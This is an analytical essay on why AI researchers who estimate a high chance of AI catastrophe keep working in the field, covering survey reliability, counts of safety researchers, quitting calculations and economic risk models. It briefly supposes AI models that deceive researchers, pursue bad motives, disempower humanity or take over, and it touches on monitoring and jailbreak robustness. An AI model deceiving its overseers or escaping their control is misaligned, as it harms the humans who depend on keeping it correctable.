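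A commenter on Grace's post objected to the 15% response rate, noting that leading medical journals expect at least 60%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that if worried researchers had been three times as likely to respond as unworried ones, the true share who give at least a 10% chance of disaster would be about 20%, rather than the survey's figure of about 40%. He considered a bias that large implausible because the invitation was vague about the topic and the biggest differences in response between demographic groups were about 1.5 to 1.

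Christiano was more concerned that typical researchers, like most of the public, haven't thought seriously about the long-run effects of AI. Their answers show an intuitive reaction that various bad outcomes are plausible. Field's finding that most AI experts barely know the term "instrumental convergence" is consistent with this. Christiano added that researchers who have studied the issue closely are, if anything, somewhat more worried. If so, more thought would not lower the researchers' estimates.

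### What the replies establish

The main defence of the numbers is their consistency. AI Impacts stresses that the median was at least 5% on all four of its questions about disaster, and the medians were the same in 2022 and 2023. This alone is modest evidence, because if people choose among 1%, 5% and 10%, the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts considerably. The means are more informative. Between the two surveys, the mean moved by only half a percentage point on the basic extinction question and by about one point on the loss-of-control question. Agreement that close is partly luck, since only about 150 people answered each of these questions in 2022. On the five-box question, which had larger samples, the mean fell by about a third.

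Grace's broader reply, made to *New Scientist* and repeated in the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, is that the exact percentage matters less than the fact that most researchers don't consider the risk minuscule. This responds well to the objection that the figures are noisy, because a person who wavers between 2% and 15% still thinks there is a serious risk. But it doesn't adequately address the odds experiment, in which changing the question moved the public's answers from non-minuscule to minuscule. Her reply holds only if researchers' answers would not change in the same way.

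### Noisy, inflated or inert

The figures are related to other things people think, so they aren't pure noise. People who have thought more about the subject tend to give higher estimates, and in Field's data those who support building AGI soon tend to fear it less. Individual answers can still change easily, especially among newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard, taken before and after an hour of talk and discussion. Of the fifteen who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, eight didn't change their answer and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study and argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Still, the difference between newcomers and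 experts is what one would expect if opinions become firmer with exposure to the subject.

People can think about the risk for a long time and still disagree. Over the tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The institute later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group began at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they barely converged. Hours of thought would probably give the Bayesian programmer a firmer number, but nobody can predict whether it would be nearer 25% or 0.1%.

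Part of that disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. A person could therefore give a high probability and feel no urgency. Most surveyed researchers probably weren't thinking of such a long period, because the median was still 5% when the question specified the next 100 years.

The odds experiment is the best evidence that the survey numbers are inflated. The Forecasting Research Institute found a further hint of this: participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. They may see the world as fragile, or they may just tend to give large numbers. But the superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, and their 0.38% estimate still implies about 30 million expected deaths.

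The survey answers would have to be inflated by a factor of 5,000 to explain the puzzle away. That is the ratio between 5% and 1 in 100,000, the limit that bridge engineers work to. Rounding and ordinary framing effects are far smaller. Only the odds experiment shows a large enough effect, and only in people who don't work on AI.

None of these experiments can show whether a belief affects what people do, because they compare answers only with other answers. Field's link between people's fears and the policies they favour is slight evidence that it does, though favouring a policy requires no sacrifice. Some insiders at AI companies insist that they mean their numbers, which is evidence that they are sincere, but people can sincerely believe something without acting on it.

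Unreflective answers are therefore a fairly good explanation for researchers like the Bayesian programmer. He may never have considered the question before the survey, and by 10% he may mean little more than "I can't rule it out". The explanation is much weaker for someone who has argued about AI risk for years and still gives 10%. The pretraining researcher probably has colleagues like that, and she may be one herself.

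### A test that could separate them

A better survey would randomly assign machine learning researchers to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage or as 1-in-X odds, with or without examples of rare events. That would separate the effects of the two changes that the institute made together. The survey would also ask about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths by lightning, which Karger suggests as a way to find out which format produces accurate answers. If researchers overestimate lightning deaths a thousandfold in percentages but get them right in odds, their percentages for extinction should be treated as much too high.

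The same researchers would then answer again some weeks later, and half of them could spend several hours in between on the best arguments from both sides. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a suitable design in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, where 1,147 people answered the same forecasting questions in the first and fifth of a series of surveys, with the format reversed.

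| If the number is | Same format, weeks later | Odds with examples | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Each person's answer moves a lot, in no consistent direction | Answers scatter | No link to the number |
| Inflated | Answers hold | Answers fall by a factor of thousands | Fit the lower number |
| Inert | Answers hold | Answers stay above about 1% | No link to the number |

Paying people for accuracy would encourage them to think, but it is difficult to do for forecasts of extinction. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who states probability p pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If her credence is q, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q, so she does best by stating her actual credence. But nobody could collect the money after an extinction, and the rule barely penalizes exaggerating a small probability.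 With a maximum penalty of $100, someone who believes the probability is 0.1% but states 5% expects to lose only 24 cents more than if she had stated 0.1%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, which doesn't require waiting until 2100. But if everyone writes 5% out of habit, the people who predict that others will answer 5% will get the best scores.

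The last column of the table needs evidence about behaviour. AI Impacts already let respondents take their $50 as a charitable donation, so a future survey could offer a fund for safety research as an option and test whether people with higher risk estimates choose it more often. Giving up $50 is much easier than giving up a job, so a serious test would also require tracking what the same researchers work on over the next few years.

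## How many researchers work on safety

Safety research has no professional register, so measuring its size means adding up the researchers at each organisation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) does this with a spreadsheet of about seventy technical organisations, including companies, charities, university groups and government institutes. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made an "intuitive guess" at its full-time equivalents, counting two half-time researchers as one.

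The estimate for 2025 was about 600 people in technical safety research and another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* also puts the earlier total at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, which indicates how rough these numbers are.

Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. McAleese listed ten technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there said there were about eighteen. He also listed 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the relevant risks. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. One reader noticed that McAleese had always revised past years' figures upward, and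 suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

The doubling since 2022 is also less certain than it appears, because McAleese found more organisations the second time. The fitted growth rate of 21% a year is based on the assumption that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded, which gives Google DeepMind thirty safety researchers in 2010. At that rate, the 2025 figure would grow to about 730 in 2026. Organisers of fellowships that train newcomers expected more than 2,000 graduates in 2026, though many graduates will not find or keep a safety job.

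### Counting papers instead

Safety papers are easier to count than safety researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained a classifier to identify safety research among English-language AI articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles more than quadrupled over that period, but the rest of the field grew too.

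The share is higher at the top conferences, even under a narrower definition of safety than ETO's. A language model sorted papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by title and abstract, and labelled 0.3% of the 2019 papers and 8.3% of the 2026 papers as AI safety. The 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The results differ from ETO's partly because they cover different years and partly because ETO counts far more AI research. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's total is over two million articles, most of which were never presented at a leading conference.

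McAleese's method also misses people who appear in the conference figures. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text could be checked, only about 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the others presumably came from ordinary machine learning groups, whose members may write one safety paper and then return to other work. McAleese concedes that the count leaves such people out. So well over 600 researchers do some safety work, even if only about 600 have made it their job.

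### What counts as safety

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes bias, explainability and robustness to noisy data as well as alignment, but excludes general gains in accuracy, most work on privacy and much of public policy. By this definition, ETO counts 93 safety articles from the engineering company Robert Bosch between 2019 and 2024, which ranks it eighth among companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) is limited to research relevant to safe AI development and counts 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined between January 2022 and July 2024.

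Robustness research shows why people disagree about how many researchers work on safety. It includes methods that help a car's camera recognize a stop sign in fog and methods that prevent users from tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon. A count by topic would include both, but only the second has much to do with catastrophe, so a count by the danger involved would leave out the first.

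Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has a similar problem. It might let researchers catch a model that is deceiving them, and it is one of McAleese's largest categories. It is also related to an older field, explainability, which might help a bank tell a customer why a program turned down a loan. ETO includes explainability, but the conference count put it in a separate class.

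McAleese's count of safety researchers includes several AI security firms, which makes sense if the worry is that criminals or hostile governments will misuse a model. Someone who worries only about models with goals of their own might leave most of those firms out.

A narrow count that includes only researchers working on catastrophic risk is more useful for comparing researchers' beliefs with their behaviour. A researcher who fears extinction but works on helping self-driving cars detect stop signs in fog hasn't acted on that fear, even if the work is valuable to drivers.

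### Inside the frontier companies

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) concludes that the people working on safety at the leading companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The numbers vary widely by company, with reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

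Six months earlier McAleese had estimated that OpenAI had 15 safety researchers, Anthropic 40 and Google DeepMind 30. OpenAI can hardly have multiplied its safety staff by thirteen in that time, so most of the difference must come from how safety work is defined. McAleese tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and said the company figures might be too low. Olson's definition is unclear. Mentat points out that alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, policing abuse by customers and writing policy are different jobs that can all be called safety.

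The choice of comparison group matters just as much. AI Impacts found working addresses for 18,459 conference authors for its 2023 survey, which gives a rough count of the researchers who publish at leading venues. For the companies, the only total here covers all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. The last row of the table is therefore based on the assumption that a quarter of employees train models or do the research behind them. The true fraction could easily be half or double that.

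| Safety workers | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 600 technical staff (McAleese) | 18,459 conference authors | 3.3% |
| 1,100 technical and non-technical staff (McAleese) | 18,459 conference authors | 6.0% |
| 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (McAleese) | 11,000 employees of those companies and xAI | 0.8% |
| 373 at all four companies (Olson) | 11,000 employees | 3.4% |
| 373 at all four companies (Olson) | 2,750 people who train models, if a quarter of employees do | 14% |

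A critic can truthfully say that under 1% of staff at these companies work on safety. A company spokesman might be able to defend a ratio of one safety worker to every seven people who build the models, though that ratio relies on a guess about the workforce. Even by the most favorable estimate, safety researchers are heavily outnumbered.

Computing power offers another measure. In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a single week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This figure doesn't show what share of people work on safety, because training a large model takes vastly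 more computing than most safety experiments do. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job so that auditors can sort capabilities research from the rest. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would still make a safety share as small as Anthropic's hard to verify.

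In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring may well reduce risk, but this figure doesn't measure how many people do safety research.

The companies' publications are also a poor guide. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 378 blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The share about safety appeared to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but Anthropic puts much of its alignment work on a separate site that Finke had not searched. A commenter raised the more basic objection that frontier companies rarely publish research that would help others build better frontier models, but are often happy to publish safety work. If that is right, their publications make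 them look more devoted to safety than they are.

### Chemists, solar engineers and oil drillers

Safety researchers make up a few per cent of the field. The usual argument is that most AI research doesn't lead towards dangerous systems, so this small share doesn't mean that nearly everyone else is helping to build something many of them consider dangerous. The "energy researcher" comparison is meant to illustrate this.

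The comparison works better if its three occupations are kept apart. Oil drillers correspond to people who make frontier models more capable, and solar engineers to safety researchers, who are working on a remedy. The Bayesian programmer is more like the chemist who measures the energy released in reactions, whose work doesn't harm the climate or do much to help it. So the comparison shows that he isn't contributing to the danger, but not that he is doing anything about it.

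A reader of Eth's essay guessed that "probably the majority" of AI researchers are like chemists, in that their work adds little to the danger. Eth agreed, though neither had counted. The publication figures make the guess plausible, because a small number of companies produce the frontier models, and most of the more than two million AI articles in ETO's corpus can have had little influence on those models. People in Field's survey also tended to doubt that existing methods can produce AGI, and a researcher with that view may sincerely, though perhaps wrongly, consider even work on language models harmless.

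The comparison is weak because better solar panels don't help anyone extract oil, while ideas in machine learning move easily from one use to another. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train image classifiers may discover a few years later that a frontier company has used it to train something else. Most papers won't be used this way, and researchers can't reasonably be blamed for failing to foresee it when one is. That excuse is weaker for more general work. A new training algorithm, a faster chip or better software for running thousands of chips together will be useful to whoever is building the largest model.

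Pretraining researchers can't say that their research is unrelated to the systems they worry about, because their job is to make the next frontier model more capable. The same is true of colleagues who design the model's reinforcement learning or keep its training run from crashing. They may all have other ways to defend their work.

Capabilities researchers at frontier companies are hard to find in the surveys, because AI Impacts contacted people who had published at conferences, and these companies keep much of their capabilities research private. Some of their staff do publish, so the sample must include a few. But the median risk estimate of 5% mostly reflects the views of other researchers, rather than those accused of contradicting themselves by building frontier AI.

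### What is left of the gap

Conference authors who see a substantial risk of catastrophe appear to outnumber technical safety researchers, even after large corrections to the estimates. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If that held for all 18,459 authors, about 7,000 of them would be worried, or more than eleven for each of McAleese's 600 technical safety researchers. If worried people were three times as likely to respond, as in Paul Christiano's pessimistic example, the true share would be about 17%, or about 3,100 authors. If McAleese also missed half of the safety researchers, there would be 1,200 of them, and worried authors would still outnumber them by about 2.6 to one. Counting part-time safety work would narrow the gap further but probably not close it, since more than nine in ten papers at the leading conferences in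 2026 were about other topics.

The contribution gap involves far fewer people. If a quarter of the employees at the four companies train models or do the research behind them, that is fewer than 3,000 people. The gap also involves their counterparts at Meta and the leading Chinese developers, and an uncertain number of people elsewhere whose methods the companies use. Some of these people think the risk is negligible, so their work on AI needs no explanation. The number of the others who would put the risk at 10% is unknown, because the large surveys don't report their answers separately.

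## Whether a career choice reveals what a researcher believes

Some critics think there is no need to survey the staff of frontier companies, because their choice to work there already shows what they believe. These critics argue that people who really saw a 10% chance of extinction would quit, so those who stay must not believe the risk is that high.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied a version of this argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," LeCun wrote on Threads. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports the explanations LeCun would consider: Amodei might be intellectually dishonest, morally corrupt, or so conceited that he thinks only he is enlightened enough to have the technology.

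LeCun's accusations imply different things about what Amodei believes. If Amodei is dishonest, he doesn't believe his own warnings. If he is corrupt, he believes them and builds AI anyway, and if he is conceited, he believes AI is dangerous in any hands but his. So even by LeCun's hostile account, someone could do Amodei's job and sincerely fear the result.

Another critic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, treats the fear as sincere in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubts that language models can become superintelligent, but accepts that Anthropic's staff think they can. He guesses that they keep going because of a "technological salvation ideology", in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it.

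The argument that people who stay in AI jobs don't believe the work is dangerous may well be right about many employees. In the online discussion *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one commenter is dismayed that most staff at AI companies don't take their leaders' warnings seriously. Another replies that this is normal, since leaders can rarely make employees believe specific things. An engineer who thinks the danger is remote has no reason to quit. The argument is much weaker for someone who says the chance of catastrophe is 10% and stays.

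### What leaving would achieve

Suppose the pretraining researcher is thinking of quitting because of the risk. The good she would do by leaving is roughly

p × s × (1 − r) × V

Here p is the probability the researcher assigns to catastrophe, s is her share in causing it, r is how replaceable she is, as a fraction, and V is the value she places on what the catastrophe would destroy. She should leave if the result is greater than what she would lose by leaving. If she stays, an observer can conclude only that she would have lost more by leaving, or that she didn't do the calculation.

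With purely illustrative values of 10% for p, 1 in 20,000 for s and 0.8 for r, her leaving lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 × 1/20,000 × 0.2, or one in a million.

The value a researcher places on a one-in-a-million reduction in people's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe depends on whom she cares about. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, the reduction is worth $50 to her if she cares only about her family of five. If she cares equally about all eight billion people, it is worth 8,000 lives saved on average.

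| Her credence | Reduction in risk if she leaves | Value if she counts only her family | Value if she counts everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | 80,000 lives |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | $50 | 8,000 lives |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | $5 | 800 lives |

In every row, the selfish researcher stays and the impartial researcher leaves. Even if the selfish researcher were certain that AI would kill her children, quitting would be worth only $500 to her. Raising the probability each assigns to catastrophe from 1% to 10% changes neither decision, so an observer mostly learns how much the researcher cares about strangers.

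Resignations are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a life is valued at $10 million, an impartial researcher who would lose $2 million by resigning should do so if she puts the chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 400,000. Her resignation would therefore be weak evidence that she puts it at 10%.

A career choice does reveal something about the credence of people in between. Suppose one of them values a stranger's life at $1,000, and leaving would still cost her $2 million. She leaves if her credence is 10%, which makes leaving worth about $8 million to her, but stays if it is 1%, which makes leaving worth about $800,000. With the other figures unchanged, the choice separates these two credences only if she values a stranger's life at between about $250 and $2,500. The observer would have to know that value, as well as her own estimates of s and r.

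The selfish result hardly depends on the 1 in 20,000 figure. If only about 3,000 people share the responsibility, leaving is worth about $330 to her family instead of $50.

Amodei's position is different because a company head has far more influence. Axios reports that he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If that meant extinction, and if his share were 1 in 20 and his replaceability 0.5, again only as an illustration, his leaving would save 50 million lives in expectation. LeCun was therefore right to find Amodei's choice more puzzling than an ordinary engineer's. An impartial person who accepted those figures would have to leave. Amodei presumably doesn't accept them, most likely because he doesn't think his presence adds to the risk.

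### When a higher risk is a reason to stay

If a researcher thinks her presence makes catastrophe less likely, s is negative and the calculation changes sign. With s at minus 1 in 20,000 and the other figures unchanged, quitting would add 8,000 expected deaths at a credence of 10% and 800 at 1%, so the more worried she is, the stronger her reason to stay. The sign also changes if she expects her replacement to be more reckless, because the replacement would add more risk than she does, making r greater than 1.

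Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee in September 2026. According to Axios, he wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it". Goedecke notes that when Christiano joined, he cited the danger of losing control in the near term. It would be unreasonable to infer from the appointment that he isn't worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, can give a similar reason for staying.

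Capabilities researchers need a longer argument to reach the same conclusion. Many of them, in Goedecke's account, expect that the first AI able to improve itself will quickly surpass every rival and then stop all other AI projects. On that view only the winner matters, so a researcher who trusts her own company more than its competitors has good reason to hurry. Jacob Coxon gave a simpler explanation when he resigned from Anthropic. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises it, researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

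These beliefs may be false, and even a true belief about competitors may not excuse anyone. But the researcher acts on them, so an observer has to account for them when inferring her credence from her career choice. They are also convenient for someone with a large salary. If pay distorts her thinking, it may change s and r, which nobody can check, without changing her 10% credence.

### Building something known to be dangerous

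In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace argues that many people might choose to use advanced AI even if it were likely to destroy humanity. Her main reason is that most of the harm of extinction falls on other people. In the example above, the family's $50 is less than a billionth of what the same reduction in risk is worth to humanity.

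In one of Grace's examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that the AI has bad motives and that handing resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, which he doesn't want. But his hiring the AI lawyer would add very little to the problem, and he won't pay thousands of dollars more to avoid that.

The other example is closer to the situation at a frontier company. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. She thinks models will become an existential threat at some scale, and gives this one a 1% chance of having reached it. She cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career. A 1% chance of losing that future therefore matters less to her than losing a tenth of her career. Calling off the project would hurt her more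 than that, so she deploys the model.

Coordination problems make matters worse. If people expect others to use enough dangerous AI to destroy humanity anyway, their own restraint achieves little, so even those who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead.

Grace expects such situations to be common, partly because people care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. She points out that people rarely send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Another reason she gives is that disaster might come decades after the decisions that caused it. That reason hardly applies to Hubinger, who is talking about the next ten years. A disaster that soon would put researchers' own families at risk, but the $50 figure was already calculated on the assumption that the whole family dies.

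### Accepting the risk for the benefits

So far V has included only what a catastrophe would destroy. A researcher might also think AI will do enough good to make a 10% risk worth taking.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model of this trade-off for society as a whole. In its simplest form, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. (He says that he made up the risk figures.) Society should continue as long as

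g / δ > v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, society should start. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop when v reaches 10.

When that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling, and society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5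 and society shouldn't run the AI at all under either value of γ.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, and lifespans double to 200 years | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
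| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, and lifespans double | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the gain and the loss are both in years of life. So two researchers with γ = 2 could agree that the risk is 10% but disagree about building AI, because only one of them expects it to cure ageing.

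The model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people find the chance of everyone dying worse, and they would accept less risk than the table suggests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, relies even more heavily on longer lives. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A better comparison, he thinks, is risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will die without it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

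(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for delay, which gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk but means that more people die of other causes first. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in his basic model is to launch immediately at a starting risk of 10%, wait about eight months at 20%, and wait about nine years at 50%. The waits get longer if people value the hundredth extra year of life less than the first. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

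Both models could justify a researcher's decision to keep building AI despite putting the risk of catastrophe at 10%. But Bostrom's model rests on a narrow moral view that counts only people alive now. In a comment on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, he wrote that he would not argue for this view as the correct one. The paper draws no policy conclusion.

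In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores both future generations and consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but it is a fair challenge to a model based on assumptions about what people ought to want.

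Bostrom's reasoning also gives some people more reason to hurry than others. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from haste, while people who are healthy and comfortable can more easily wait for a safer launch. A well-paid researcher of thirty is in the second group, though she might still want to hurry for her parents' sake, or for profit and glory. Selfishness doesn't necessarily make people cautious. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept an even higher risk.

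A few researchers would not mind much if humans lost control to AI. Qureshi, summarising the writer Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews with frontier researchers, reports that a small group holds what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. They are indifferent to a future run by AIs, or even prefer it. For them V is small, and it could be negative. Someone who thinks a civilisation of AIs would be 90% as good as a human one would expect an AI takeover to destroy only a tenth of the future's value. They could sincerely put the risk at 50% and still feel little need to stop.

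### Savings and bets

Some economists look for researchers' real beliefs in their investments instead of their jobs. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen argues that people's bets on falling prices, explicit or implicit, reveal what they really believe. He tells people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall far enough. Few of them do, and he suspects that deep down they expect things to turn out all right.

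Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied that in many of the bad scenarios, prices would crash during a period of alarm, while people were still alive to collect.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. He thinks this makes sense because they believe that AI will become immensely powerful and that this might then lead to extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

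Cowen's test works for someone who expects a slow and visible disaster. *You can't really bet on doom* concedes this, since a gradual catastrophe would probably hurt the AI companies too. Someone who expects extinction to come with little warning has no use for put options. Her portfolio therefore reflects how she thinks the disaster would unfold, and is weak evidence of how likely she thinks it is.

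A direct bet on extinction is no better at revealing what a researcher believes. Nobody can collect after an extinction, so an optimist would have to pay the pessimist now and get the money back with interest if humanity survives, which is almost the same as a loan. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should be willing to repay $111 at the end of that time for every $100 borrowed, on top of normal interest. That adds about one percentage point a year, a difference that is hard to separate from the effect of people's other reasons for borrowing.

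Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill them, because either prospect gives them less reason to save. Borrowing heavily or stopping pension payments therefore wouldn't show that a researcher is pessimistic, since she may expect AI to make everyone rich.

### Choices that would be more informative

A career choice shows how likely a researcher thinks an AI catastrophe is only if the same researcher would choose differently at 1% than at 10%. Deciding whether to quit doesn't show this for most people, because one person's departure changes so little that they would make the same choice at either probability.

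Whether a researcher supports a halt that binds every company reveals more about her beliefs than her career choice does. Suppose the pretraining researcher cares only about her family of five, and a halt would cut the risk in half but cost her $1 million in shares. If she puts the risk at 10%, the halt is worth $2.5 million to her, so she should support it. If she puts the risk at 1%, it is worth $250,000, so she should oppose it. Even if she is entirely selfish, her view of the halt depends on how large she thinks the risk is, unlike her decision to quit.

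She could sincerely say 10% and still oppose the halt because she hopes AI will cure her father's cancer. An interviewer should therefore also ask what benefits she expects. She also risks little by stating an opinion on a halt, since it won't decide whether one happens. Campaigning for a halt against her employer's wishes would be better evidence of what she believes.

A move from capabilities to safety research inside the same company, at the same pay, would also be evidence of what a researcher believes, because money would explain little of the move. A commenter in the discussion *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* argues that a capabilities expert who switched to alignment would be evidence that technical insight leads to fear of AI. The commenter considers people who have always worked on alignment much weaker evidence, just as it is no surprise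 to find theologians who believe in God.

A survey that tracked the same researchers for years would also help. If a researcher's estimate of the risk rises from 2% to 20% while her salary and her concern for strangers stay about the same, a change in her work is probably due to the estimate. If her work doesn't change, the estimate may not affect what she chooses to work on, or she may think that her work reduces the risk. Asking her whether she thinks her work raises or reduces the risk would help to distinguish these explanations.

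For now, what people say when they have little to gain is better evidence of what they believe than the fact that they stay in their jobs. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. Researchers without a company to promote are worried too. Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Coxon, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but admit in private that they are afraid. This is one man's account, and he had just resigned in protest, but if he is right, some of the people who stay think the risk is higher than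 they say in public.

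## The argument that it will happen anyway

The calculation for the pretraining researcher assumed that a replacement would do four-fifths of what she does. Many people in her position would say that a replacement would do all of it, so that her leaving would achieve nothing, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not she helps.
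- If she leaves, someone else will do her work and the technology will arrive just as soon.
- That person would probably care less about the danger than she does.
- So she may stay, and perhaps she ought to.

If someone else would take a researcher's place, that shows only that it is permissible for her to stay. To show that she ought to stay, the argument must also assume that her replacement would be less careful, because otherwise the outcome is the same whether she stays or leaves.

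The argument also conflates whether very powerful AI will arrive with when it will arrive. Its arrival may be inevitable in the long run without being inevitable in any particular year. If safety researchers could make good use of extra time, someone who makes it arrive sooner does some harm, even if it would have arrived eventually.

### George and the weapons laboratory

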